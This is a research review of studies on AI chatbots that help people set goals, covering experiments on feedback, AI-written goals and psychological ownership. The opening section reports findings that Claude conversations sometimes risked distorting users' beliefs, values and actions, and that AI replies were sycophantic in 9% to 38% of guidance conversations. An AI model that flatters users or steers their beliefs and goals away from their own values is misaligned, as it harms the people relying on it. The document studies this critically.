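People also ask general chatbots what to do with their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 for signs that this was harming people. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

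Anthropic considers a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own or her actions less consistent with her values. It gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. After talking to Claude, she might start to put job titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she actually cares about, which comes close to acquiring the wrong goal.

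Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each conversation from none to severe, and also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as expressions of regret. The approximate rates were:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
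|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users generally asked Claude what to do or write, and usually accepted the answer. Some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". This sounds very much like a lack of psychological ownership, though of a message instead of a goal.

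The rates of potential can overstate actual harm. Sharma and colleagues classed a conversation as severe for actions if the user handed over many decisions across different areas of life. Someone who let an excellent assistant pick all her goals could fall into this category even if every goal suited her. The researchers regard their figures for signs of actual harm as a likely lower bound, because they saw each conversation separately and people don't always come back to complain. The automated ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

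The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, though part of this drop comes from the method, which counted regret as one of the signs. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

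Many companies use a preference model instead of training directly on such ratings. The model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, so rewarding Claude with this model's scores would do little to encourage or discourage such replies.

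More recent data suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users and selected those in which people asked for personal guidance. It reports sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After the company used guidance data in training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

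Most people also seem to stay in charge when they work with Claude. Anthropic let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through a tool that hid the transcripts. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. But the lab was studying how people get work done, and someone who firmly directs Claude when editing a report may defer to it much more when asking about her marriage.

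All these studies concern posts, answers and advice. None of them recorded people's goals before and after using the system, so nobody knows how often a flattering reply leads to a goal that someone pursues for months. The effect on goals could be smaller than the rates suggest, because people ignore a lot of advice and may soon drop a plan that a chatbot praised. It could also be larger, because one bad goal can direct hundreds of later actions.

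### The case for using ratings and repeat use

What users approve of and return to is still useful evidence. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. An employee who rejects a suggested goal as irrelevant to her job is probably right, and her employer's software has no better source for this information. Even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the engagement algorithm's choices overall.

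Repeat use may be more informative than immediate approval. Milli and colleagues point to a recommender system by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues that judges whether its recommendations match users' more reflective preferences by modeling when they return. Someone may click on a silly video without thinking, but she has less reason to come back next week if she feels she wasted her evening. In the points-per-hour experiment, users' willingness to return was weakly in line with their ratings of goal quality, but their satisfaction was not.

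When a user returns to a goal-recommending assistant, it can be a good or a bad sign. A student might come back because she has finished her chapter and wants help choosing what to do next, or because she no longer trusts herself to choose. Sharma and colleagues found severe dependence, in which users seemed unable to get through the day without the AI, in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. A good assistant might also teach the student to set goals so well that she stops using it, which would look like a failure in the company's usage statistics.

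Asking students for the rating a month after they accept a goal would help with some of this. The assistant would also need to ask students who had abandoned their goals or stopped using the app, because those who stayed are more likely to be pleased with the advice.

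## Five chatbots compared: guidance, suggestions and feedback

A chatbot can let users choose their own goals and help only with the wording and the plan. Schimpf and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in a preregistered experiment. Criticising people's drafts made their goals much more specific and their plans much better, while offering examples hardly helped. But people who used the most capable chatbot were less inclined to act than people who typed their goal into something that worked like a form.

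The researchers recruited 576 people in the UK through Prolific between 17 and 22 December 2024, and analysed data from the 543 who passed two attention checks. Each person installed an iPhone app, spent 10 to 15 minutes with one of five chatbots, assigned at random, and then filled in a questionnaire. People could bring any goal, such as getting a promotion or learning Python.

### One marathon goal, five chatbots

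Suppose a woman opens the app because she wants to run a marathon.

**The form** sends her two long messages. One sums up the advice of goal-setting theory, including when to set a learning goal, and the other explains if-then plans. She types "run a marathon next year" and then "go for a run this evening". The bot accepts both, and she is finished. This was the control condition, though its messages contain most of the advice that the other bots give.

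**Guidance.** This bot splits the same advice into steps. The user picks a type of goal, makes it specific, adjusts its difficulty, chooses an action and then chooses a cue for that action. The messages are scripted rather than generated by a language model, and the examples are about swimming. The bot goes to the next step regardless of what the user writes.

**Guidance and suggestions.** GPT-4o summarises what she has written and offers three examples at each step, now about marathon training. The bot still moves on if she gives "this evening" as her cue.

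**Guidance and feedback.** GPT-4o checks each answer and asks about whatever is missing. If she writes "run a marathon", it asks by what date, and then how she would measure success. If she gives "this evening" as her cue, it tells her this is vague and asks for a more concrete situation, such as arriving home from work. She reaches the next step only when the model judges her answer complete. Its instructions forbid it from giving examples, so she has to supply every detail herself.

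The full bot combines guidance, suggestions and feedback. It makes the same checks but can also offer examples at the start of a step and when it asks her to improve an answer.

### Effects on goals and plans

Independent raters scored each goal from 0 to 4, with up to two points for the time frame and two for a measurable outcome. "Run a marathon next year" would get about one point for each. The raters also scored each plan from 0 to 4, with one point each for an if-then format, a suitable action, a clear time and a place. Participants rated the difficulty of their own goals.

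| Average score | Form | Guidance | Guidance and suggestions | Guidance and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Plan quality (0–4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.71 | 3.44 |

The scripted guidance bot did better than the form on both specificity and plan quality, so part of the benefit doesn't require AI. Adding feedback to guidance improved both much further, with a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7 for specificity and 1.3 for plan quality. Adding suggestions to guidance improved neither. The full bot's goals were slightly more specific than the feedback bot's (p = .044), but Schimpf and colleagues advise caution about this result because they ran so many tests.

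The scoring method partly explains the size of the gain from feedback. The feedback bot's instructions define a specific goal as one with a clear time and a measurable outcome, the same two things the raters scored. The bot kept people at that step until they had provided both. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o can reliably get people to meet a checklist. A form with a required date field might achieve some of this too, but the researchers didn't test one.

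The way plans were scored also put the form at a disadvantage. A plan that wasn't in if-then format scored 0, whatever else it contained. The rubric lists "I will run tomorrow at 6pm" as an example of a plan that scores 0, although it names an action and a time. The form explained the format once, while the guidance bot took people through the action and the cue separately. Some of the difference between 0.85 and 2.11 is probably due to format.

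None of the bots raised the difficulty ratings of people's goals, although the researchers had predicted that guidance, suggestions and feedback all would. These ratings don't show whether the goals were objectively harder, because a bot that pushes someone to aim higher may also show them how to reach the goal, which could make it seem easier. People may also have set ambitious goals from the start because they knew researchers would read them.

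### Why suggestions did so little

The suggestions may even have made plans slightly worse. Plans made with suggestions scored 1.79, compared with 2.11 for plans made with guidance alone. The researchers tested only whether suggestions improved plans (p = .978). A one-sided test for a decline would give a p-value of about .02 before any correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence of harm, but it makes an undetected benefit unlikely.

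The bots with suggestions also produced the two lowest difficulty ratings. This is odd, because at one step the model was instructed to suggest ways to make the goal more challenging, by shortening the time frame or raising the target, and to keep the suggestions to about ten words. For someone who wants to learn how to train for a marathon, it might have suggested choosing a training strategy today, which shortens the time frame but hardly makes the goal more demanding.

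An example can show the marathon runner what a good answer looks like, but she can still give a bad one, which feedback would catch. However, only the bots with feedback could also stop her from moving on, so the comparison involves more than examples and criticism. A bot that pointed out the missing date once and then let her continue might have had a smaller effect.

Users noticed little of this difference. In the questionnaire, users of the suggestion bot agreed about as strongly as users of the feedback bot that their chatbot had answered questions and flagged missing details (p = .84), although only the feedback bot was designed to do so. A company that asked its users whether they had received useful feedback could easily conclude that the two designs were equivalent.

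Schimpf and colleagues recommend adding suggestions to feedback to help people act on criticism. They also note that they tested only one version of the feature. A newer model might write better examples than GPT-4o did in 2024. Suggestions might also be more useful to people who don't have a goal yet, whereas everyone in this experiment had to bring one.

### Intention and commitment

The motivation ratings mostly went the other way:

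| Average rating | Form | Guidance | Guidance and suggestions | Guidance and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |
| Goal commitment (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Social presence (1–7) | 3.76 | 3.81 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 4.34 |

Intention to act was significantly lower with the full bot than with the form (p = .005), by about half a standard deviation. The result for commitment is less clear because the paper contains two versions of it. In the main text, the full bot's total effect on commitment is −0.10 and not significant (p = .127), yet commitment is described as reduced in the discussion. In the appendix, the same effect is −0.24 and significant (p = .005). The appendix is probably right, because the averages differ by 0.26, which would be significant given the reported spread of scores. Commitment was therefore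 probably lower with the full bot, by about 0.4 standard deviations, though still close to 4 out of 5.

The fall in intention may partly result from how the researchers measured it. They asked each person how likely she was to carry out the action in her own plan, not how keen she was on her goal, and the plans differed between groups. Someone who used the form might have rated "go for a run", while someone who used the full bot might have rated "when I get home on Tuesday, I'll research training plans at my desk". Doing the research on Wednesday or in the library wouldn't count as carrying out that plan, so a woman who is equally keen in both cases should give the detailed plan a lower rating.

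The averages fit this explanation quite well. Intention was highest with the form, which had by far the worst plans, and lowest with the two bots that had the best plans. The explanation fits the commitment ratings less easily, because those were about the goal, not the planned action. But it does mean the drop from 5.87 to 5.22 doesn't measure only lost motivation.

People with slightly lower intentions but good if-then plans may also do more than people with higher intentions and vague plans. The experiment ended on the day people set their goals, so it can't show whether they do.

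### A more human chatbot

The researchers had expected the full bot to raise commitment by seeming more human. They called this social presence and measured it with statements such as "I had a sense of human contact". Earlier research had found that people are more committed to goals they set publicly, and a chatbot that responds to what someone writes might have a little of the same effect.

The mediation analysis found this effect and a larger one in the opposite direction. According to the appendix, the full bot raised social presence by 0.56 points compared with the form. Each point of social presence was associated with 0.14 points more commitment, so the indirect effect was 0.56 × 0.14, or about +0.08. The direct effect was −0.32, which brings the total to −0.24.

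If these estimates are causal, the full bot would have lowered commitment by a third more without its human manner. But the researchers didn't randomly assign social presence, and someone may find the chatbot more personable because she is already excited about her marathon. To test the effect of a human manner properly, researchers could have two bots ask the same questions, one in a warm conversational tone and the other in an impersonal one.

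Schimpf and colleagues suggest that chatbots could act more as accountability partners. Their experiment wasn't meant to test this, and they told every group that they might ask about progress later.

### Why better goals might motivate less

Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations for the lower commitment. One is that the conversation made users more aware of the effort their goals required. Someone who wants to run a marathon, for example, may not think about running four times a week in winter until they set a date and a training schedule. If this were the main reason, users of the more capable bots should have rated their goals as harder or less attainable than users of the form did. They didn't rate them as harder, and ratings of attainability didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .45). However, some users may have scaled their goals down during the conversation,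 which would hide the effect.

Concreteness might also reduce motivation when the effort is small. According to construal level theory, people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. An abstract description keeps people thinking about why they have a goal, while planning a cue and a place shifts their attention to the practicalities. The suggestion bot's results don't fit this explanation well. Its goals were far less specific than the feedback bot's and its plans much worse, yet commitment was practically the same, at 3.93 and 3.96.

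Another possible explanation is reactance, the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom. Being asked for a deadline three times could provoke it, but the suggestion bot never delayed anyone. Strong reactance would probably also have shown in people's ratings of their attitudes towards the chatbot and their enjoyment of it, which didn't differ significantly between the groups.

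People may also have felt less autonomy without feeling annoyed, though the researchers didn't measure autonomy. A user who accepts the bot's deadline, target and cue makes fewer decisions and may feel that the goal is less her own. This fits the low commitment with the suggestion bot better than it fits the results for the feedback bot, whose users had to provide the details themselves.

Fatigue is a more mundane explanation. The form needed only two replies, while the designers built the app to handle conversations of more than 30 turns. The researchers don't report how long people spent with each bot. But the full bot scored no worse than the form for ease of use, so its users at least didn't find it hard work.

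Lower commitment could also benefit people. Someone who vaguely wants to run a marathon may realise, once she has to choose a date, that she doesn't want to spend her winter training. She might be better off running a 10-kilometre race or learning the piano. Schimpf and colleagues consider it possible that lower commitment protects people from pursuing the wrong goals. This was plausible in their experiment, because people had no help in deciding whether their goal suited them before they started to refine it.

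All these explanations predict lower commitment, so another experiment that only compares average commitment won't distinguish them. Researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Visible effort | Show a random half an estimate of the weekly hours, without changing the wording of the goal |
| Concreteness | Ask a random half to write down why the goal matters after they finish the plan |
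| Reactance | Give a random half a button that lets them keep their own wording and move on |
| Less autonomy | Randomly vary who supplies the details of an equally specific goal, and ask how freely people chose it |
| Fatigue | Give users of the form an unrelated task of the same length |
| Realism | Follow people for several months and ask about the goals they dropped |

Some of these changes might raise commitment in any group. For example, writing down why a goal matters could also help people who used the form, so researchers would need to check whether it helps users of the full bot more.

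If the benign explanation is right and the full bot makes people realistic, their commitment right after the conversation should predict their later progress better than commitment does among people who used the form. Some of the form's users would feel very committed only because they hadn't thought about the training yet. Commitment should also fall mostly for goals that people are later glad they dropped. If it falls just as much for goals they later wish they had kept, the bot has discouraged them from pursuing worthwhile goals.

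Schimpf and colleagues suggest preventing this problem by helping people examine a goal before refining it. A chatbot could ask what larger ambition the marathon serves, or use mental contrasting, a technique in which people compare the future they want with the obstacles they face now. This might not raise average commitment, but it would let people drop an unsuitable goal before spending 15 minutes refining it.

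### Feedback on students' goals

Schools and universities have tried similar feedback over longer periods. *Goal-Setting in Primary School with LLM Personalised Feedback* (Taru, 2025) followed 31 pupils aged 10 to 13 at a school in Tallinn, who spent six weeks working on goals such as keeping a tidy desk. Half of them, chosen at random, got comments from GPT-4o, and the others got none. Pupils with feedback generally wrote longer goals and progress reports and rated their progress slightly higher, but the differences were rarely significant.

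Both the pupils and their teachers described the feedback as motivating, but nobody measured how committed the pupils were to their goals, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the lower commitment among adults. Attendance is slightly more informative. About 85% of the pupils with feedback took part in every session, compared with roughly half of the control group, though that may only show that an app is more fun when it responds.

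*Towards a large-language-model-based chatbot system to automatically monitor student goal setting* (Hew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that identifies university students' goals and plans from their conversations and comments on them. The goals it identified closely matched those identified by human coders, and students found it useful. Those who found it most useful for setting goals also learned more, but this could easily be because stronger students appreciate such tools more. The study didn't examine whether the chatbot affected students' motivation.

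The most relevant evidence on later action comes from a study whose chatbot did not use a language model. In *Scaling goal-setting interventions in higher education using a conversational agent*, Martins Van Jaarsveld, Wong and colleagues (2025) had Dutch students set one academic goal a week for five weeks in 2022. They randomly assigned participants to receive guidance, feedback, both or neither, and analysed 78 students. Two researchers scored each goal from 0 to 8. As feedback, the chatbot gave the student a pre-written comment on the goal's weakest feature before they set the next one.

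Students with neither kind of help wrote poor goals throughout, averaging about 1 out of 8, while those with both averaged about 4. Students who got only feedback improved from 0.82 in the first week to 2.58 in the last. This result usefully adds to the experiment with five bots because these students could have ignored the comments. They seem to have learned something about writing goals, whereas a bot that requires a date before continuing may only teach people to supply one.

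The study gives weaker evidence that adding feedback to guidance improves goals. In the first week, before anyone had received feedback, students who would get both already wrote better goals than students with guidance alone (4.53 compared with 3.19). That difference was due to chance and accounts for much of the later gap.

Neither guidance nor feedback had a significant overall effect on how fully students felt they had achieved their goals, and students didn't report working harder on them either. The correlation between goal quality and attainment was 0.08. With 78 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.29, so the study rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

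Self-rated attainment is also a rather unfair way to compare vague goals with specific ones. A student who resolves to "study more" can call almost any week a success, while one who resolves to summarise two chapters by Thursday may finish one and a half and report a partial failure, though she may well have done more work. In a follow-up, Martins van Jaarsveld, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing goal attainment in higher education with a scripted conversational agent* that students need further support to act on good goals, and turn to helping them monitor and reflect on their progress.

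## Goals written by a language model

Chi and colleagues compared goals written by an AI with goals people wrote on their own. The AI's goals were much better formed, but people cared less about them and had acted on fewer of them two weeks later. The researchers attribute this to a loss of psychological ownership. That is probably part of the explanation, but the AI also chose what the goals were about, and it may often have chosen the wrong topics.

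### How people got their goals

In early 2026, the researchers recruited 470 American adults through Prolific, leaving out anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone first answered eight questions about their general self-efficacy. They then wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time and energy had gone and what they had found rewarding or frustrating.

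The researchers then randomly split people into two groups. One group read a paragraph about SMART goals and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, GPT-5.2 drafted three SMART goals of the same length from each person's reflection. The researchers instructed it to use plain language in the first person, as if the user had written the goals, and to choose three clearly different themes. People in this group had to retype the goals word for word, so that both groups typed a similar amount. They couldn't change or reject anything.

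Suppose the doctoral student writes that marking took up her whole autumn and that she loved a week by the sea with her sister. GPT-5.2 might give her three goals: mark for at most six hours a week, phone her sister every Sunday, and go for three walks a week until June. These are sensible, but if she had written her own goals, one might have been about her novel, which she left out of the reflection because she hadn't worked on it all year.

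### Better wording, less commitment

The table shows the average scores from the first session. All the ratings except the SMART score are the participants' own.

| Measure | Self-written goals | AI-written goals | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART score (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
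| Self-efficacy for the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Perceived difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Perceived clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15, not significant |

Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the SMART scores. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap (4.29 compared with 3.06), so the gap doesn't come only from one model scoring another's style highly. The effect size (d = 2.26) is so large partly because the AI's goals all scored almost the same (SD = 0.14). A large gap is also unsurprising because GPT-5.2 had instructions to meet the same five criteria that the raters used. People who received the AI's goals didn't find them significantly clearer than other people found their own.

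People felt less capable of achieving the AI's goals, even though they rated them as less difficult. Chi and colleagues had predicted that people would feel at least as capable, because better-structured goals should seem more attainable. The wording of the question may explain the result, since it asked whether people could accomplish the goal in the stated time frame. The student knows that phoning her sister is easy, but may doubt that she will still be doing it every Sunday in June.

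Ownership scores also varied much more with the AI's goals (standard deviation 1.90) than with self-written ones (0.86). A standard deviation of 1.90 is very wide for an average near the middle of the scale, so some people must have felt that the AI's goals were very much their own, while others felt almost no connection to them.

### What people did in the next two weeks

After two weeks, 332 people came back, in similar proportions from both groups. They first wrote down what they remembered of their goals, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the originals. People who had written their own goals remembered both the topics and the details better, though the paper doesn't report the size of the difference. The AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines, so there was more detail to remember, but this can't explain why people with those goals also remembered the topics less well.

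The researchers then showed people their goals and asked whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each. Of those with self-written goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The size of this 26-percentage-point gap depends on using two goals as the cutoff. On average, people with self-written goals acted on 1.95 of their three goals (65%) and people with AI-written goals acted on 1.43 (48%), which is still a substantial difference (d of about 0.55).

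Some of the difference may come from the kinds of goals people had. Someone writing her own goals could choose to continue an existing habit, such as running on Saturdays, and then act on the goal without changing anything. GPT-5.2 could write such a goal only if the person had mentioned the habit in her reflection.

GPT-5.2 also had to choose three different themes, while people writing their own goals could stick to one. A person who resolves to lose weight, run five kilometres and cook at home can make progress on all three in a single day. She would need three separate actions if her goals were about fitness, savings and friendship. This difference could easily affect how many people acted on two or more goals.

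The answers were also self-reported, and one small step counted as a yes. People may be more embarrassed to admit neglecting a goal they wrote themselves than one an AI gave them. The groups probably did differ in how many people acted on their goals, since commitment and memory differed in the same direction, but the exact percentages are less certain.

People showed little sign of coming to see the AI's goals as their own. Average ownership in that group was 4.19 at first and 4.23 after two weeks. Two weeks may be too short for this, especially if someone has hardly worked on the goal.

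Among people who returned, commitment fell by 0.41 points for self-written goals and only 0.05 for AI-written ones. People may have been excited about their own goals in January and then calmed down. Chi and colleagues instead call this a floor effect, meaning that commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to fall much further. That seems less likely, because commitment to those goals averaged about 4.5 on a scale that starts at 1. After two weeks, commitment was still 1.3 points higher for self-written goals.

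### How much of the effect ran through ownership

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the loss of commitment ran through the loss of ownership. The calculation has three steps:

1. People with AI-written goals reported 2.03 points less ownership.
2. Among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.635 points more commitment. (The paper's other estimates imply this figure.)
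3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −1.29 points. Commitment fell by 1.52 points in total, so the share that ran through ownership is about 85%.

Differences in felt ownership statistically accounted for 84% to 108% of the gap between people with AI-written goals and those with self-written ones in commitment, importance and self-efficacy for the goal. A share above 100% means that, among people who felt equal ownership, those with AI-written goals gave slightly higher ratings.

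These shares are so high partly because the questions overlap. The ownership scale included a statement about feeling a strong personal connection to the goals, and the importance question asked whether a goal reflected what the person truly wanted. It would be strange to agree strongly with one and disagree with the other. People also answered both in the same session and apparently rated their commitment before their ownership, so someone who didn't feel committed to a goal may have concluded that it wasn't really hers.

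The SMART score explained none of the differences in ownership, commitment, importance or self-efficacy for the goal, though it accounted for most of the difference in perceived difficulty. Chi and colleagues conclude that ownership matters for motivation and formal quality doesn't. But their experiment was a poor test of formal quality. Almost all the AI's goals had nearly the same high score, so they had to estimate the effect of quality mainly from differences among self-written goals. People may have written vaguely about the goals they cared about most and precisely about routine ones, such as going to the gym, which could hide a benefit of precise wording. Better wording didn't make up for whatever people lost when the AI wrote their goals, but it might still help if they kept choosing and writing their own.

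Ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action. The estimate implies that ownership raised the odds of acting on self-written goals by about 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 125%. The other two thirds or so of the effect came from something else, or from parts of ownership that the questionnaire missed.

Chi and colleagues say the causal direction is unambiguous because they measured ownership two weeks before action. But a third factor could still cause both. The student might feel that the novel is her own goal, and also work on it, because she has wanted to write it since she was twelve. If so, giving her more ownership of a goal about marking might not make her more likely to act on it.

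### Wrong goals or the wrong author

Because everyone answered the same reflection questions, Chi and colleagues attribute the later differences to who wrote the goals. But people who wrote their own goals could use everything they knew about themselves, while GPT-5.2 had only each person's short reflection on the past year. By design, the questions were not about goals, so many reflections probably contained little about what the person wanted next.

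The experiment therefore changed both who chose the goals and who worded them. If GPT-5.2 often chose goals that people didn't particularly want, people would rate those goals as less important, feel less committed to them and act on them less, even if they had no objection to an AI's wording. The large drop in importance ratings fits this explanation at least as well as the one about authorship.

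If the AI chose the goals badly, designers could have it ask people what they want before it writes any. But better guesses about people's wishes won't help much if people are less motivated by any goal that an AI has worded.

Researchers could ask participants to name three things they want to achieve, in a few words each. A random half would then write these up as full goals themselves, and GPT would do it for the others. Any remaining difference in commitment would come from the wording, since both groups chose their own aims. A third group could receive GPT's goals with a reason for each and permission to change them.

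Having people retype a goal that they can't change and that comes with no explanation is an extreme form of help, and real assistants usually let people edit. The researchers argue that retyping, if anything, made the loss of ownership smaller, because it took some effort. But it could also have made the loss larger, because copying someone else's promises in the first person is a bit like writing lines as a punishment at school, and people rarely feel attached to what they write that way.

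### Ownership of AI-assisted writing

Experiments on other kinds of writing suggest that people do lose ownership when an AI supplies the words, even if the ideas are theirs. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, studied 31 people who produced short stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. Everyone wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write three others from prompts of different lengths. These were their average ownership scores on a seven-point scale:

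| How people produced the story | Ownership |
|---|---|
| Three-word prompt | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Wrote it themselves | 6.29 |

People used the longer prompts to supply more of the plot, and the stories became more like what they had written. But in a second experiment with 34 other people, even prompts of 200 to 250 words, longer than the story itself, produced an average of only 4.54, compared with 6.19 for writing alone.

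The people who received AI-written goals had also written about as much as they got back: at least 100 words, in return for 90 to 150. Their average ownership score of 4.19 is fairly close to the scores for long prompts. The questionnaires and tasks differ, so this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the loss of ownership would have occurred even if GPT-5.2 had picked the right goals. It is harder to say whether people would also have been less committed, because the long prompts were for short stories, which people don't have to carry out as they do goals.

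Making small edits to an AI's draft may not be enough to make people feel that the text is theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people created four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI's draft for another, chose a third from three AI drafts, and were given a fourth written by the AI. People felt much less ownership of the three AI-drafted cards than of their own, and ownership didn't differ significantly among those three. Editing gave people a greater sense of control than choosing or being given a card. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of editing on ownership, and the 30-word limit left people little room to personalize the draft.

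Chi and colleagues cite this research for a small loss of ownership from AI assistance (d of about 0.21), but that figure comes from a second experiment, in which an AI wrote all the postcards. The researchers told the 96 participants that an AI had written one card and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. People felt slightly more ownership of the card they attributed to the AI, perhaps because they saw the AI as a tool. In the first experiment, the difference in ownership between writing a card and having an AI draft it was far larger. The large loss of ownership when an AI writes people's goals is therefore in line with earlier research.

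The comparison with Sasha also raises the possibility that people would accept the same goal more readily from an AI than from a human coach. The experiment with goals couldn't test this because no group received goals from another person.

Chi and colleagues hope that an AI with access to people's history, values and constraints could write goals that feel more like their own. Draxler and colleagues tested a weaker kind of personalisation by training the model on writing by half the participants. This made the text more like theirs but had no detectable effect on their sense of ownership. But the training mostly changed the style, and a goal's content probably matters more. The student won't feel more attached to a limit on marking just because it sounds like her, but she might if the AI knew that the extra hours were for her novel.

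### People with low self-efficacy

The loss of ownership was greater among people with low general self-efficacy. The published estimates imply that people one standard deviation below the average lost about 2.5 points, compared with about 1.6 points for people one standard deviation above it.

The researchers then estimated how much commitment people lost through lower ownership. This indirect effect was −1.57 points for people with lower self-efficacy, −1.29 for those with average self-efficacy and −1.01 for those with higher self-efficacy. The researchers describe the loss of ownership as about 55% larger for people low in self-efficacy, which is a comparison with people high in self-efficacy. The figures above measure commitment, but the ratio is the same for ownership because the analysis assumes that losing a point of ownership lowers everyone's commitment by the same amount. Compared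 with an average person, the loss for someone low in self-efficacy is only 22% larger.

This pattern could also arise from the limits of the scale. Suppose confident people give somewhat higher ratings to any goal. The difference would be easy to see with AI-written goals, which average 4.19, but not with self-written goals, because almost everyone already rates those near the top of the scale. Confident people would then appear to lose less ownership even if the AI affected everyone in the same way. The effect is also small, explaining only another 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

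People felt less capable of achieving the AI's goals, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly with their self-efficacy (p = .53). The paper doesn't report whether people low in self-efficacy were especially unlikely to act on the AI's goals, which would matter more than their ratings.

Chi and colleagues find their results paradoxical because they believe people low in self-efficacy are the most likely to ask an AI for help. They support this with general works on self-efficacy rather than data on who uses AI. They did ask participants how often they used AI, so they could check whether the less confident ones used it more.

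*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with the help of GPT-4.1 and, after every exchange, rated their confidence that they could do the task alone. Confidence generally fell during the session, while trust in the AI rose. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the AI to edit their text directly, while those whose confidence recovered asked more often for review and feedback. People with stable confidence felt more like the author of the final essay, and measures of how they used the AI's text were consistent with what they reported.

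This fits the idea that people who doubt themselves hand over more of the work. But the finding is about confidence in one task, which can change within minutes, rather than a general trait. The study also can't show whether the low confidence or the handing over of work came first. Someone might lose confidence because she watched an AI rewrite a paragraph better than she could.

### Whether people think less

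When an AI writes a goal, the user may also skip the thinking that would have helped her understand and remember it. Chi and colleagues compare this to "metacognitive laziness", which means letting an AI plan, monitor and evaluate one's learning.

The term "metacognitive laziness" comes from *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 117 university students wrote an essay and then revised it with ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist tool or no help. The essays revised with ChatGPT improved by about two points more than those in each of the other groups. But the students who used ChatGPT didn't learn significantly more about the topic or do better at applying what they had learned.

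The evidence that these students were lazy is mixed. They read less of the source material than students without help, but they went back to the instructions and the scoring guide more often, and planned and monitored their work about as much. They looked less reflective only when compared with students who had a human expert or a checklist. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no specific measure of metacognitive laziness.

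They also found no significant difference in intrinsic motivation. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the study in arguing that leaving such thinking to an AI can reduce intrinsic motivation. The argument may be right, but this experiment doesn't support it. People did remember the AI's goals less well, which is better evidence that they thought less about the goals, but the reason may have been that the goals didn't interest them.

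### Four proposals for better assistants

Chi and colleagues propose that assistants should guide people through writing their own goals, revise people's drafts instead of producing new ones, and measure how much people feel their goals are their own. They also propose giving people with low self-efficacy more prompts and choices without writing for them. Their experiment tested none of these proposals, because it only compared goals that people wrote alone with goals that the AI wrote completely.

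Schimpf and colleagues' chatbots come closest to testing guidance. Commitment was probably about 0.4 standard deviations lower with the full bot than with a form, and the drop with AI-written goals was about three times as large. The two experiments used different scales and comparisons, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that guidance reduces motivation less than handing over the whole task does.

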